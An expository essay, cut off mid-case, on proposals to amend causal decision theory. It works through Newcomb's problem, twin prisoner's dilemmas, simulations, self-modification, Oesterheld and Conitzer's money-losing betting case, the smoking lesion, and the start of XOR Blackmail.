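# Amending causal decision theory to take account of predictors and simulations

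## How causal decision theory evaluates an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a person whose choice somebody else has already predicted. The main complaint against CDT comes from the same puzzle. A prediction made last week is not an effect of what the agent does today, so an agent who follows CDT does not let the prediction vary with her choice, even if she is nearly certain that the two match. Some philosophers think that she should, and that she should also let the choices of copies and computer simulations that will choose as she does vary with her own. They have tried to amend CDT to allow this while keeping the idea that an act's value lies in what it brings about, though defenders of CDT reply that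 it needs no amendment.

### Decision problems and expected utility

All sides in this dispute take decision theory to be about instrumental rationality, which is rationality in choosing means to given ends in light of one's beliefs. They also write down a choice in the same way. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis that defends one of the amendments, Barnett takes the following version from the decision theorist James Joyce.

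A decision problem consists of lists of acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states describe aspects of the world outside her control, and an act together with a state determines the outcome. Exactly one item on each list comes true. The agent has a credence function, Cr, which assigns a probability to each item and to every proposition built from the items with "not" and "or". She also has a utility function, U, which measures how much she wants each of these propositions to be true. Barnett assumes that she can do any amount of calculation, so mistakes in arithmetic never explain a bad choice.

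An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. According to the expected utility principle, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Advocates of causal decision theory and of its rivals accept this principle but disagree about how to interpret "if the agent performs the act".

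A student who wonders whether to study for an exam shows why the reading matters. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives him these utilities:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, so it *dominates* studying. But studying raises the student's chance of passing, say from 0.2 to 0.9. With those probabilities, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study. If he concluded from dominance that he should go out, he would be treating passing as a state, something outside his control, when it depends on what he does.

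Nobody disputes this verdict. The dispute is over which kind of dependence has to be absent before an agent may treat something as a state. Passing could depend on studying in the sense that studying makes it more likely that he passes, or only in the sense that news of his studying would make an observer more confident that he will. For the student both are true. Barnett calls the relation that a theory lets vary with the choice its *decision-relevant dependence*; the agent holds everything else fixed while she compares her options. In CDT the relation is causal. (If one uses ordinary conditional probability instead, the result is evidential decision theory, which has a section of its own below.)

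### What an act brings about

CDT's account of instrumental rationality follows from that choice. It treats an act as a means and values it by what the agent can expect it to bring about. Whatever she cannot influence is a background common to all her options. If she is unsure what that background is, she divides her credence among the possibilities in the same way for every act.

Causal decision theory is usually said to favour options with good effects, but Brian Hedden has pointed out that this is slightly inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adopts his correction that the theory favours options which would have good outcomes if the agent took them. An outcome can include things that the act did not cause. If an agent with a million dollars in the bank picks up a coin, the million is part of the outcome of picking up the coin. It would also be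 part of the outcome of leaving the coin where it is, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, used a case without a predictor to separate influence from evidence. The case appears in a letter of his printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will have the gene for it. T did not have the gene. The gene also makes people more inclined towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer to be an academic. But he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father and that he will therefore die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Although the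 man's choice should change his estimate of who his father is, it has no effect on which man that is.

### Causal graphs and interventions

To calculate with this distinction, Barnett uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs to represent which things influence which. A graph has a node for each relevant variable, such as the agent's act or the contents of a bank account, and an arrow from one node to another when the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a cycle. The *parents* of X are the nodes with arrows into X, and its *descendants* are the nodes reachable from X by following arrows. Each node has a table of the agent's credences in its possible values, given the values of its parents. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives her credence in a complete course of events.

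Two conditions tie the graph to the agent's beliefs about correlation. The first is that if two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, they must have a common cause, unless the correlation appears only when one already knows of a shared effect. The second, the causal Markov condition, is that once one knows the values of a variable's parents, learning the variable's own value gives no further evidence about anything except its descendants. In Nozick's case, FATHER is a common cause, with an arrow to DISEASE and a path through the scholarly tendency to CAREER. Career and disease are therefore correlated, but for someone who already knows who the father is, the career is no further evidence about the disease.

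To evaluate an act, the agent supposes an *intervention* on the node for her act. She writes do(ACT = a) and proceeds as follows.

1. She sets ACT to the value a by hand, and removes every arrow that leads into it.
2. She leaves her credences about everything that is not a descendant of ACT as they were.
3. She works forward along the arrows that lead out of ACT, and calculates how probable each value of each descendant now is, until she reaches the outcome.

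Joyce, whom Barnett follows here, treats an intervention as a kind of supposition that the agent makes about her own act. The word suggests somebody reaching into the world from outside, but that meaning is not intended.

In symbols, let x\* be the value to which she sets a variable X, let z be any combination of values for the variables that do not descend from X, and let y be any combination for those that do. The new credence is

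Cr(x\*, y, z | do(X = x\*)) = Cr(x\* & y & z) / Cr(x\* | z),

and every value of X other than x\* gets credence 0. The division removes one factor from the product of tables, namely the factor that described how X used to depend on its parents. If one now adds up the right-hand side over all the combinations y, what remains is Cr(x\* & z) / Cr(x\* | z), which equals Cr(z), the credence she had in z to begin with. So the rule that the agent holds fixed whatever lies outside her influence does not have to be added to the calculation separately. It is a consequence of the formula.

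Nozick gives no figures, but suppose the man thinks S and T equally likely to be his father, and that a child of S becomes an academic with probability 0.8 and a child of T with probability 0.2. If he learned that he was going to be an academic, his credence that S is his father would rise to 0.8. If he instead supposes an intervention that makes him an academic, the formula gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, his original credence. The same holds for baseball. The probability that he has the disease is therefore the same for either career, so his preference for the academic life decides the matter.

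The expected utility of an act under CDT is then

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(ACT = a)) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o. Other authors state the theory in other terms: Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the agent's credence in conditionals of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen", and David Lewis, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, averages over full hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her act. Joyce discusses versions that shift her credence towards possible worlds in which she performs the act, and he and Pearl argue, as Barnett reports, that the prominent versions yield the same probabilities once one has described the causal situation correctly.

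### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle that divides the field, and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. The agent knows all of this.

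| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Barnett prefers a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes. A rich psychologist stops the agent on a Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he paid a million dollars into her bank account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept it. Barnett puts the psychologist's accuracy at 99 per cent, both for people who accept and for people who refuse. The structure is the same as in the original problem, and people still call refusing "one-boxing" and accepting "two-boxing". But this version makes it harder to forget that the payment was settled before she chose.

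In the causal graph for the problem, the prediction and the act have a common cause, which Barnett labels POLICY. This is the agent's settled way of turning decision problems into acts. The psychologist has studied it, or something that reveals it, so an arrow runs from POLICY to PREDICTION, and another runs from PREDICTION to BOX, the contents of the opaque box. An arrow also runs from POLICY to ACT, and BOX and ACT determine OUTCOME. When the agent intervenes on ACT, she removes the arrow from POLICY to ACT. She then works out the act's effects by following the arrows forward from ACT, and these do not lead to BOX.

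Let q be her credence that the million is there, and let utility be proportional to money. Then

EU(one-boxing) = 1,000,000q

EU(two-boxing) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever q is. The predictor's reliability affects q, but a change in q changes the value of both options equally. If the agent starts out 90 per cent confident that she will one-box, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100, then q is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. One-boxing is then worth $892,000 and two-boxing $893,000. If she is instead 90 per cent confident that she will two-box, q is 0.108, and the options are worth $108,000 and $109,000. She would much rather discover that she is in the first position, but under CDT she should still two-box in both.

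Most of the amendments in this report aim to change this verdict. It was unpopular from early on. By Nozick's count in Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 letters that readers of *Scientific American* sent in about the problem favoured taking the single box, and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Nozick thought that two-boxing was right, but he did not think the case of the two possible fathers proved it. He wrote that anyone who argues from an easy case to a hard one should explain why the hard one seems hard.

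### The twin and the replica

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people who are kept apart must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *twin* version, the two are psychological duplicates who reason alike and know it. Barnett gives it the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; and if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent's twin has already decided in another room, and the two do not communicate.

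If q is now the agent's credence that her twin has cooperated, cooperating is worth 1,000,000q and defecting is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. An agent who follows CDT defects, and fully expects that her twin has defected too.

Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that it is no accident of the payoffs that the sums come out the same. He retells the dilemma so that a prisoner defects by taking a thousand dollars from a transparent box, and if he declines it, his partner receives a million. Each prisoner then faces three facts: he may take a thousand; he may also receive a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he does; and he will receive the million if and only if his partner declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem has the same first two facts, but its third is that he will receive the million if and only if somebody predicts that he will decline the thousand.

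Lewis argues that the prediction does not have to come before the choice, because putting it in the past is only one way to make sure that the choice cannot affect it. Nor does anyone have to believe the prediction. A machine could carry out a process whose result would justify a prediction, and pay out the million according to that result, without anybody drawing the inference. The problem requires only what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process". His prime example is simulation, which involves making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, an arrangement of beads on an abacus, or another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner.

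An ordinary fellow prisoner is a poor replica of the agent, but Lewis answers that a poor replica is enough. With a thousand at stake against a million, causal and evidential calculations of expected value disagree once the agent thinks the predictive process, averaged over her two options, is more than 50.05 per cent reliable. He concludes that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoners' Dilemma are the same problem, and that people who decline the thousand in one should decline it in the other. He would take it in both, however alike the prisoners are.

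Barnett concludes that a decision theory should treat dependence on predictors as decision-relevant if and only if it treats dependence on simulations that way. This is surely right for the calculation in CDT, since the formula does not distinguish a forecast from a duplicate's choice. The step from predictor to replica is less secure than the step from replica to predictor, though. Lewis's argument shows that a replica is one way of making a prediction, but not that every prediction involves a replica. In Barnett's own version of the case, the psychologist may have relied on a gene, which does not deliberate, or on a set of Rorschach tests. This makes no difference to some amendments, but it matters to any that rely on a simulated agent who thinks as the real one does.

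### Four parts that an amendment can change

Proposals to amend CDT differ in which components of the formula for EU(a) they replace. One component is the dependence relation, which do( ) represents. In CDT, the outcome can vary with the act only along causal arrows. An amendment could also count another relation, such as the logical relation between two computers that run the same program, or it could keep to causation and take a broader view of what an act causes.

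The formula also specifies which variable the agent intervenes on. This is ACT, the last event before the outcome. But the Newcomb graph has an earlier node, POLICY, with causal arrows to both the act and the prediction. If the agent intervened on POLICY instead, the contents of the box would vary with her choice, and the calculation would still follow only causal arrows.

Cr is the agent's credence at the time of the choice, after she has taken account of everything she has observed. Gibbard and Harper describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million sets q to 1, and two-boxing then gives her $1,001,000 for certain. If she evaluated her options using the credences she had before she looked, she would still be uncertain about the prediction.

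The remaining part is the agent's belief about which instance of herself she is. This belief is easy to miss because it does not appear in the formula. The usual calculation assumes that she is the woman on the street on Monday and that the psychologist made his prediction on Friday. If he made it by running a simulation detailed enough to have her thoughts, then the simulation was already looking at a thousand-dollar bill on Friday and wondering whether to take it. An agent who cannot tell whether she is that simulation has to allow that her act might be a cause of the prediction. CDT's own formula may then give a different answer, with no change to the dependence relation or to the thing varied.

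## The arguments for and against amending the theory

Most arguments for amending CDT begin with how badly people who follow it do in Newcomb's problem. In the version that Barnett uses, the agent has watched the psychologist make his offer to two hundred people. A hundred of them refused the thousand dollars and a hundred accepted, and he was wrong about one person in each group. By the rules of the problem, they received the following sums:

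| | Million in the account | Nothing in the account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (one-boxed) | 99 people with $1,000,000 | 1 person with $0 | $990,000 |
| Accepted (two-boxed) | 1 person with $1,001,000 | 99 people with $1,000 | $11,000 |

### The wealth argument

Philosophers call the argument from the last column "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis.

1. People who one-box in Newcomb's problem reliably end up richer than people who two-box.
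2. Money is all that anyone in the problem wants, and each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last.
3. Instrumental rationality is a matter of getting what one wants, so a choice that reliably leaves people with far less of it than the alternative would is not rational.
4. Therefore two-boxing is not rational.

Both sides accept the first premise. Schwarz, who thinks two-boxing is right, grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with a thousand. The second premise is a stipulation, so the argument depends on the third.

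Joyce's objection, which Barnett reports and endorses, is that comparing average winnings compares people who were not offered the same thing. The agent believes, by the definition of the problem, that nothing she does now will affect the prediction. Some amount, $N, is already in her account, and her options are to have $N or $N + 1,000. The columns of the table show this. Of the hundred people whose accounts held the million, the one who accepted got $1,000 more than any of the 99 who refused. Of the hundred whose accounts held nothing, the 99 who accepted each got $1,000 more than the one who refused. Refusers have the higher average only because nearly all of them had the million in their accounts, while nearly all the accepters had nothing in theirs.

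Joyce's reply explains how a two-boxer can be poor and still have made the best of her situation, but it does not settle which comparison she ought to make. She does not know which column she is in, and her own choice would be strong evidence about it. Joyce thinks this evidence is irrelevant because the two-boxer cannot move herself from one column to the other. Someone who thinks the prediction should vary with the choice will compare the 99 refusers who have a million each with the 99 accepters who have a thousand each. The reply shows that a person who already believes that only causal influence matters can consistently accept that one-boxers end up richer, but it gives no separate reason for that belief.

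Lewis replies that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor gives the million to people he expects to choose irrationally, so in Lewis's view a rational person is not at fault for missing it. No theory can earn the most in every problem, since, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, somebody could always set up a problem that pays agents simply for using a rival theory. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays people for what he expects them to do, whatever theory they use. A person who was going to refuse the bill out of superstition would have received the million too. The million is therefore a reward for irrationality only if refusing the bill is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

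Wolfgang Spohn accepted Lewis's reply for decades. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) recalls that he worked out his own version of CDT in 1976 and was an ardent two-boxer from then on. More recently the reply had come to sound self-pitying to him, and he now thinks it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". This change of mind does not refute Lewis, and Spohn would probably agree, since he bases his case mainly on a causal model in which the agent's decision is itself a cause of the prediction. He still finds it overwhelmingly plausible that some version of CDT is right, but he argues that a causal decision theorist should one-box.

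### Barnett's argument from tracking

Barnett wants to reach the same verdict, one-boxing, without the wealth argument. He thinks that argument evaluates choices by how various kinds of people fare in the long run, from no particular person's point of view, whereas a decision theory has to evaluate them by what the agent believes when she chooses. He thinks those beliefs are enough to support one-boxing.

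The agent knows that her act does not cause the prediction. But she also knows that the psychologist is very reliable, so his prediction tracks what any agent in this situation does, including her. Whatever she chooses, she can infer from her choice what he predicted and what is in her account. Barnett concludes that the dependence between her choice and the prediction is relevant to her decision even though it is not a direct causal link, so she must not hold the prediction fixed while she varies her act.

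A defender of CDT can agree with all of this except the conclusion. The two-boxer knows the psychologist is reliable and expects to find only a thousand dollars in her account after she accepts the bill. She accepts it because she thinks her choice merely reveals what is there. Nozick's man with two possible fathers could also infer something about the past from his choice of career, but hardly anyone thinks he should choose baseball for that reason. Barnett agrees that not every such inference should count. He thinks people should hold fixed an inherited condition that inclines them towards a choice when they deliberate, even if the choice is good evidence of the condition.

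So tracking has to mean something more than reliable inference. According to Barnett, a predictor forms his prediction by reflecting the agent's way of making decisions, perhaps by simulating it, while her way of making decisions has no influence on her genes. The two cases do differ in this way, and CDT's own causal graphs represent the difference. But a two-boxer can accept this too, because although her way of making decisions influenced the psychologist on Friday, her choice on Monday about whether to take a thousand-dollar bill has no influence on him.

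As a refutation of CDT, the argument begs the question, because "decision-relevant" in its conclusion covers exactly the kind of dependence that CDT excludes. Barnett probably does not mean it as a refutation. He calls the dependence intuitive, describes one-boxers as a vocal minority among philosophers, and says that his task is to develop a theory that suits their intuitions and retains the strengths of CDT. On this reading, the argument is a starting point for people who are already drawn to it. Two-boxers also assume a good deal when they hold N fixed, but they can give a reason. They regard an act as a means, and an act is not a means to something it does not help to bring about. Barnett has yet to give a comparable reason why dependence on predictors should matter to someone who is choosing means.

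### Changing oneself before the prediction

An agent who follows CDT will sometimes arrange to become a one-boxer. Suppose she learns on Thursday that the psychologist will examine her on Friday and make his offer on Monday, and that she can change how she will choose. A computer program might do this by rewriting part of its code. The change would come before the examination and influence it, so under CDT the prediction counts as one of the change's effects. At the psychologist's usual accuracy, she can expect $990,000 if she turns herself into a one-boxer and $11,000 if she remains a two-boxer. She should therefore make the change, and would pay up to $979,000 for it.

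Suppose that the psychologist scanned her brain on Wednesday and will base his prediction on that scan alone. By Thursday she can no longer influence the prediction. She will end up with $N if she makes herself a one-boxer and $N + 1,000 if she leaves herself alone, so she should decline the change even if it is free. Even if the psychologist can tell from the Wednesday scan who will change herself on Thursday, so that nearly everyone who makes the change gets a million dollars, CDT gives her no reason to make it. On Thursday she faces Newcomb's problem again, with changing herself in place of refusing the bill.

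The change on Thursday also need not make her one-box with every predictor. Suppose one psychologist scanned her on Wednesday, an equally reliable one will scan her on Friday, and both will offer her a thousand-dollar bill the following Monday. According to CDT, the best rule for her to adopt on Thursday is to refuse the bill from any psychologist who examines her after the change and accept it from any who examined her before. On Monday she will therefore take the first psychologist's bill and refuse the second's, although the two offers are otherwise alike. Someone who thinks she should refuse both cannot get that result by letting her modify herself, and will have to amend the theory. A defender of CDT will regard the difference as correct, because her decision on Thursday could affect only the Friday scan.

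Critics find it suspicious that an agent who follows CDT on Thursday would pay to stop herself from following it on Monday. Joyce answers that becoming a certain type of agent and taking the bill are separate acts, performed at different times and with different effects. She can still influence the prediction on Thursday but not on Monday, whatever type of agent she has become. He says it is therefore consistent to hold both that two-boxing is the better choice and that it is better to be the type of person who one-boxes.

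Oesterheld and Conitzer, both critics of CDT, think that this answer succeeds for Newcomb's problem. The agent loses causal control over the contents of the box at the moment of the scan, so it makes sense for her to see things differently before and after it. They add that an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) changes her mind in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. Before she looks, she would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would be good evidence that the million is there. After she has looked, her choice is no longer evidence of anything she does not know, so she takes both.

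The argument from self-modification to one-boxing on Monday requires the further premise that if it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had. Barnett himself denies that this premise holds in general. He and Joyce disagree about what the agent can choose on Monday. Joyce thinks that she can only wish for the options that a one-boxer has, while Barnett thinks that by refusing the bill she would also be choosing to have been the kind of agent who refuses.

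### A bet that loses money

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer ends up with less money than she could have had, but she does not lose any. If she expects the opaque box to be empty, she will not pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a problem in which an agent who follows CDT gives away money she could have kept by doing nothing.

A seller offers two boxes, B₁ and B₂, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe that his prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of randomising her choice that he cannot predict.

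Whichever box the buyer takes, the probability that it contains the $3 is 0.25. She pays $1 for a box worth an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the seller makes an average of $0.25. She would do better to buy nothing, as she would if she followed EDT.

Under CDT she has to use her credences about what is already in the boxes, without adjusting them for the choice that she is evaluating. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller predicted B₁ and B₂, and let p₀ be her credence that he predicted that she would buy nothing. There is money in B₁ unless he predicted B₁, so her credence in that is p₀ + p₂, and her credence that there is money in B₂ is p₀ + p₁. The two credences add up to

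2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1, so one of them must be at least ½. Buying that box has an expected utility of at least ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50, and buying nothing is worth $0. She should therefore buy a box. As soon as she has paid, she will take her own choice into account and agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller made his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer treats her choice on Tuesday like any other event she can predict. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She has now lost money for certain, although she could have kept it all by declining both offers. The two offers form a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that guarantees a loss. An agent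 who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew that she was going to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the trouble is not only with how CDT works on Monday.

### Replies to the betting case

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which is a reply to any defenders of CDT who may say that nobody could predict her well enough. She is going to take one of the two boxes, so he would be right half the time if he guessed. If he is right with probability ½ + ε, he makes a profit on average by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box that he expects her to leave. With an accuracy of 55 per cent, he can put in $2.10. She then values one of the boxes at at least $0.05 more than its price, and he makes an average of about 5.5 cents per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had, by October 2020, reportedly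 beaten its human opponents 61 per cent more often than it lost to them, over some 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with a copy of its source code can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would help the buyer, but CDT gives her no reason to prefer it. She will consider it only if she is indifferent between the boxes, and an extra cent in one of them may end her indifference. Even if she would toss a coin, the seller could watch for it and empty both boxes when he sees her do so. CDT does take this effect into account, so she goes back to choosing a box in a way that he can predict.

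Another reply, borrowed from Joyce's treatment of self-modification, is that the buyer's views on Monday and Tuesday differ because she is in a different position each day. This works less well here than in Newcomb's problem, where the scan comes between the two points of view. Here the seller made his prediction on Sunday, before either decision, and the buyer loses no control over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. The only difference is that on Tuesday the choice is her present one, and CDT treats an agent's present choice differently from her future choices. The reply also would not help with the simpler case, in which she makes a single decision and still expects to be worse off once she has made it.

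A more promising reply is that the calculation relies on the wrong credences. Schwarz objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options by what the buyer believes before she deliberates. In his preferred version of CDT, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when she knows what she is about to do. No option meets this condition. If she is about to buy one box, she will think the money is probably in the other. If she is about to buy nothing, she will think both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, she can expect a profit, which would be $0.50 if each box had an even chance of containing $3. An agent who followed EDT would decline to buy and get nothing.

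This refutes the claim that every causal theory tells the buyer to buy. But Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulated that the seller can foresee her choice however she makes it, and Schwarz agrees that if the seller can foresee how her indecision will end, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks it intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box. He does not derive that preference from his version of the theory, though, and he allows that someone might say rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. An agent who expected to buy a box on Tuesday would then have reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday, and Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be.

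Schwarz also discusses a case by J. Dmitri Gallow that poses a harder problem for his own version of CDT. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has already predicted both choices. He has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the box after that. Suppose she takes A, as predicted. If he predicted that she would then swap, A holds the debt and B is empty, so she loses $60 by swapping and $100 by keeping A. If he predicted that she would keep A, it is empty and B holds $100, so she gains $40 by swapping and nothing by keeping A. Swapping is $40 better either way, even once she knows that she will swap. If the predictor never errs, an agent who swaps is certain to lose $60, while one who follows EDT keeps her box and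 breaks even.

Schwarz gives an answer here much like Lewis's. Anyone who watched many people go through the procedure would see that the first box an agent takes is empty if she follows EDT and holds a debt of $100 if she follows CDT. He concludes that the set-up disfavours people who follow CDT, though less obviously than Newcomb's problem does. The answer is no weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, but it will not persuade anyone who rejected it there.

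Oesterheld and Conitzer call their own case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, and a version that uses the buyer's credences before deliberation seems hard to defend against it. The case is weaker evidence for one-boxing. Two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem, so the agent's credences do not matter there. In the betting case, no option is better in every state. Buying a box gains $2 if it is full and loses $1 if it is empty, so CDT's verdict depends entirely on how likely the buyer thinks it is that each box is full. One could therefore answer the case by changing how CDT handles her credences, while still treating the prediction as fixed.

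Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one such change. The buyer has a set of credence functions rather than a single one. On one of them B₁ is probably empty, on another B₂ is probably empty, and she judges each option by the function on which it looks worst. Both purchases then look bad, so she buys nothing. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that she turns down both bets even though they are roughly complementary, since whenever one box is empty the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair.

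Another possible amendment would let the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have had her commit to before her first decision. She would then decline to pay the $0.20, since a plan to buy nothing costs less than a plan to opt out. But the amendment makes no difference when the boxes are her only decision, and in that case she still expects to lose money. It can also make an agent's choice depend on a trivial earlier decision. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Friday and offers her Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, her first decision came before the scan, and under the amendment she should take one box. If she made no decision before the scan, she should take both.

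In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow proposes a causal theory whose recommendations do not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, go further and reject the principle that one should never choose an act when another would turn out better in every state that one cannot influence. They still defend two-boxing, but they argue from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value, and two-boxing always has the higher actual value. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that their betting case closely resembles an earlier one by Spencer and Wells.

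## Letting the act count as evidence

An agent in Newcomb's problem can infer from her own choice what the predictor predicted, but under CDT she ignores this inference when she compares her options. One way to amend the theory is to let her use it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) lets her use it fully, so she values each act by how things probably are given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes them to be that way. A more cautious amendment still has her value acts by their effects, but lets her inclination towards an act change her beliefs about what the predictor did.

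### The evidential formula

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, used ordinary conditional probability where CDT uses an intervention:

EU_EDT(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | a) · U(o), where Cr(o | a) = Cr(o & a) / Cr(a).

Here Cr(o | a) is the credence the agent would have in o if she learned that she was going to do a. She no longer removes the arrows that lead into ACT, so the act can be evidence about its causes and about anything else those causes influence. The expected utility of an act measures how good the news would be that she was going to perform it.

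Barnett applies the formula to a psychologist who is right 99 times in 100:

EU_EDT(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU_EDT(two-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

These are also the average winnings of the two groups of a hundred people in the previous section. CDT used the same probability of the million, q, for both options, whereas EDT uses 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. If the psychologist's accuracy is r, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. The two are equal when r is 0.5005, which is where the figure of 50.05 per cent comes from. Someone who follows EDT will therefore one-box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above that figure, which is barely better than chance.

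EDT is also simpler to apply than CDT, because the agent needs no causal graph and does not have to work out in advance which facts lie outside her control. The student who wondered whether to study for his exam can list passing and failing as if they were states, and EDT still recommends studying, because it uses the probability of passing given that he studies. But the formula is simple because it does not distinguish what an act causes from what it merely reveals. EDT therefore gives up the idea that acts are means, and most philosophers treat it as a rival to CDT rather than a version of it.

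### Smoking and the lesion

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His example was Newcomb's problem, which, as Barnett points out, will not persuade someone who already favours one-boxing. To persuade her, a critic needs a case in which she too thinks the agent should ignore the news.

The standard example is the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017), the agent lives in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people there have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99 per cent of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

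Suppose for simplicity that she thinks smokers always have the lesion and abstainers never do. By the evidential formula, abstaining is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and smoking is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, show that renaming the variables turns either problem into the other. An agent who follows EDT abstains, giving up a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing her chance of having the lesion. Under CDT she holds that chance fixed and smokes.

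Few people defend abstaining in the smoking lesion problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, unlike Newcomb's problem. *Egan and Agents*, which proposes a revised form of EDT, takes a milder case from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have found that chocolate does not cause migraines, but the bodily state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. Coco has no reason to give up chocolate, even though his eating it would be evidence that a migraine is coming.

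Anyone who wants to both one-box and smoke must find a difference between the psychologist and the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point to one that CDT recognises. An agent who follows CDT would gladly bind herself to one-box if the psychologist had yet to make his prediction. But even before the cancer took hold, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that would do nothing to prevent it. The two problems therefore differ in what she could once have influenced. A two-boxer can grant this and reply that the agent can influence neither the prediction nor the cancer by the time she chooses.

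### Paying for good news

A case called XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein introduced in 2015, puts more pressure on EDT. (XOR is a logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest psychologist who never errs finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

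- the house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

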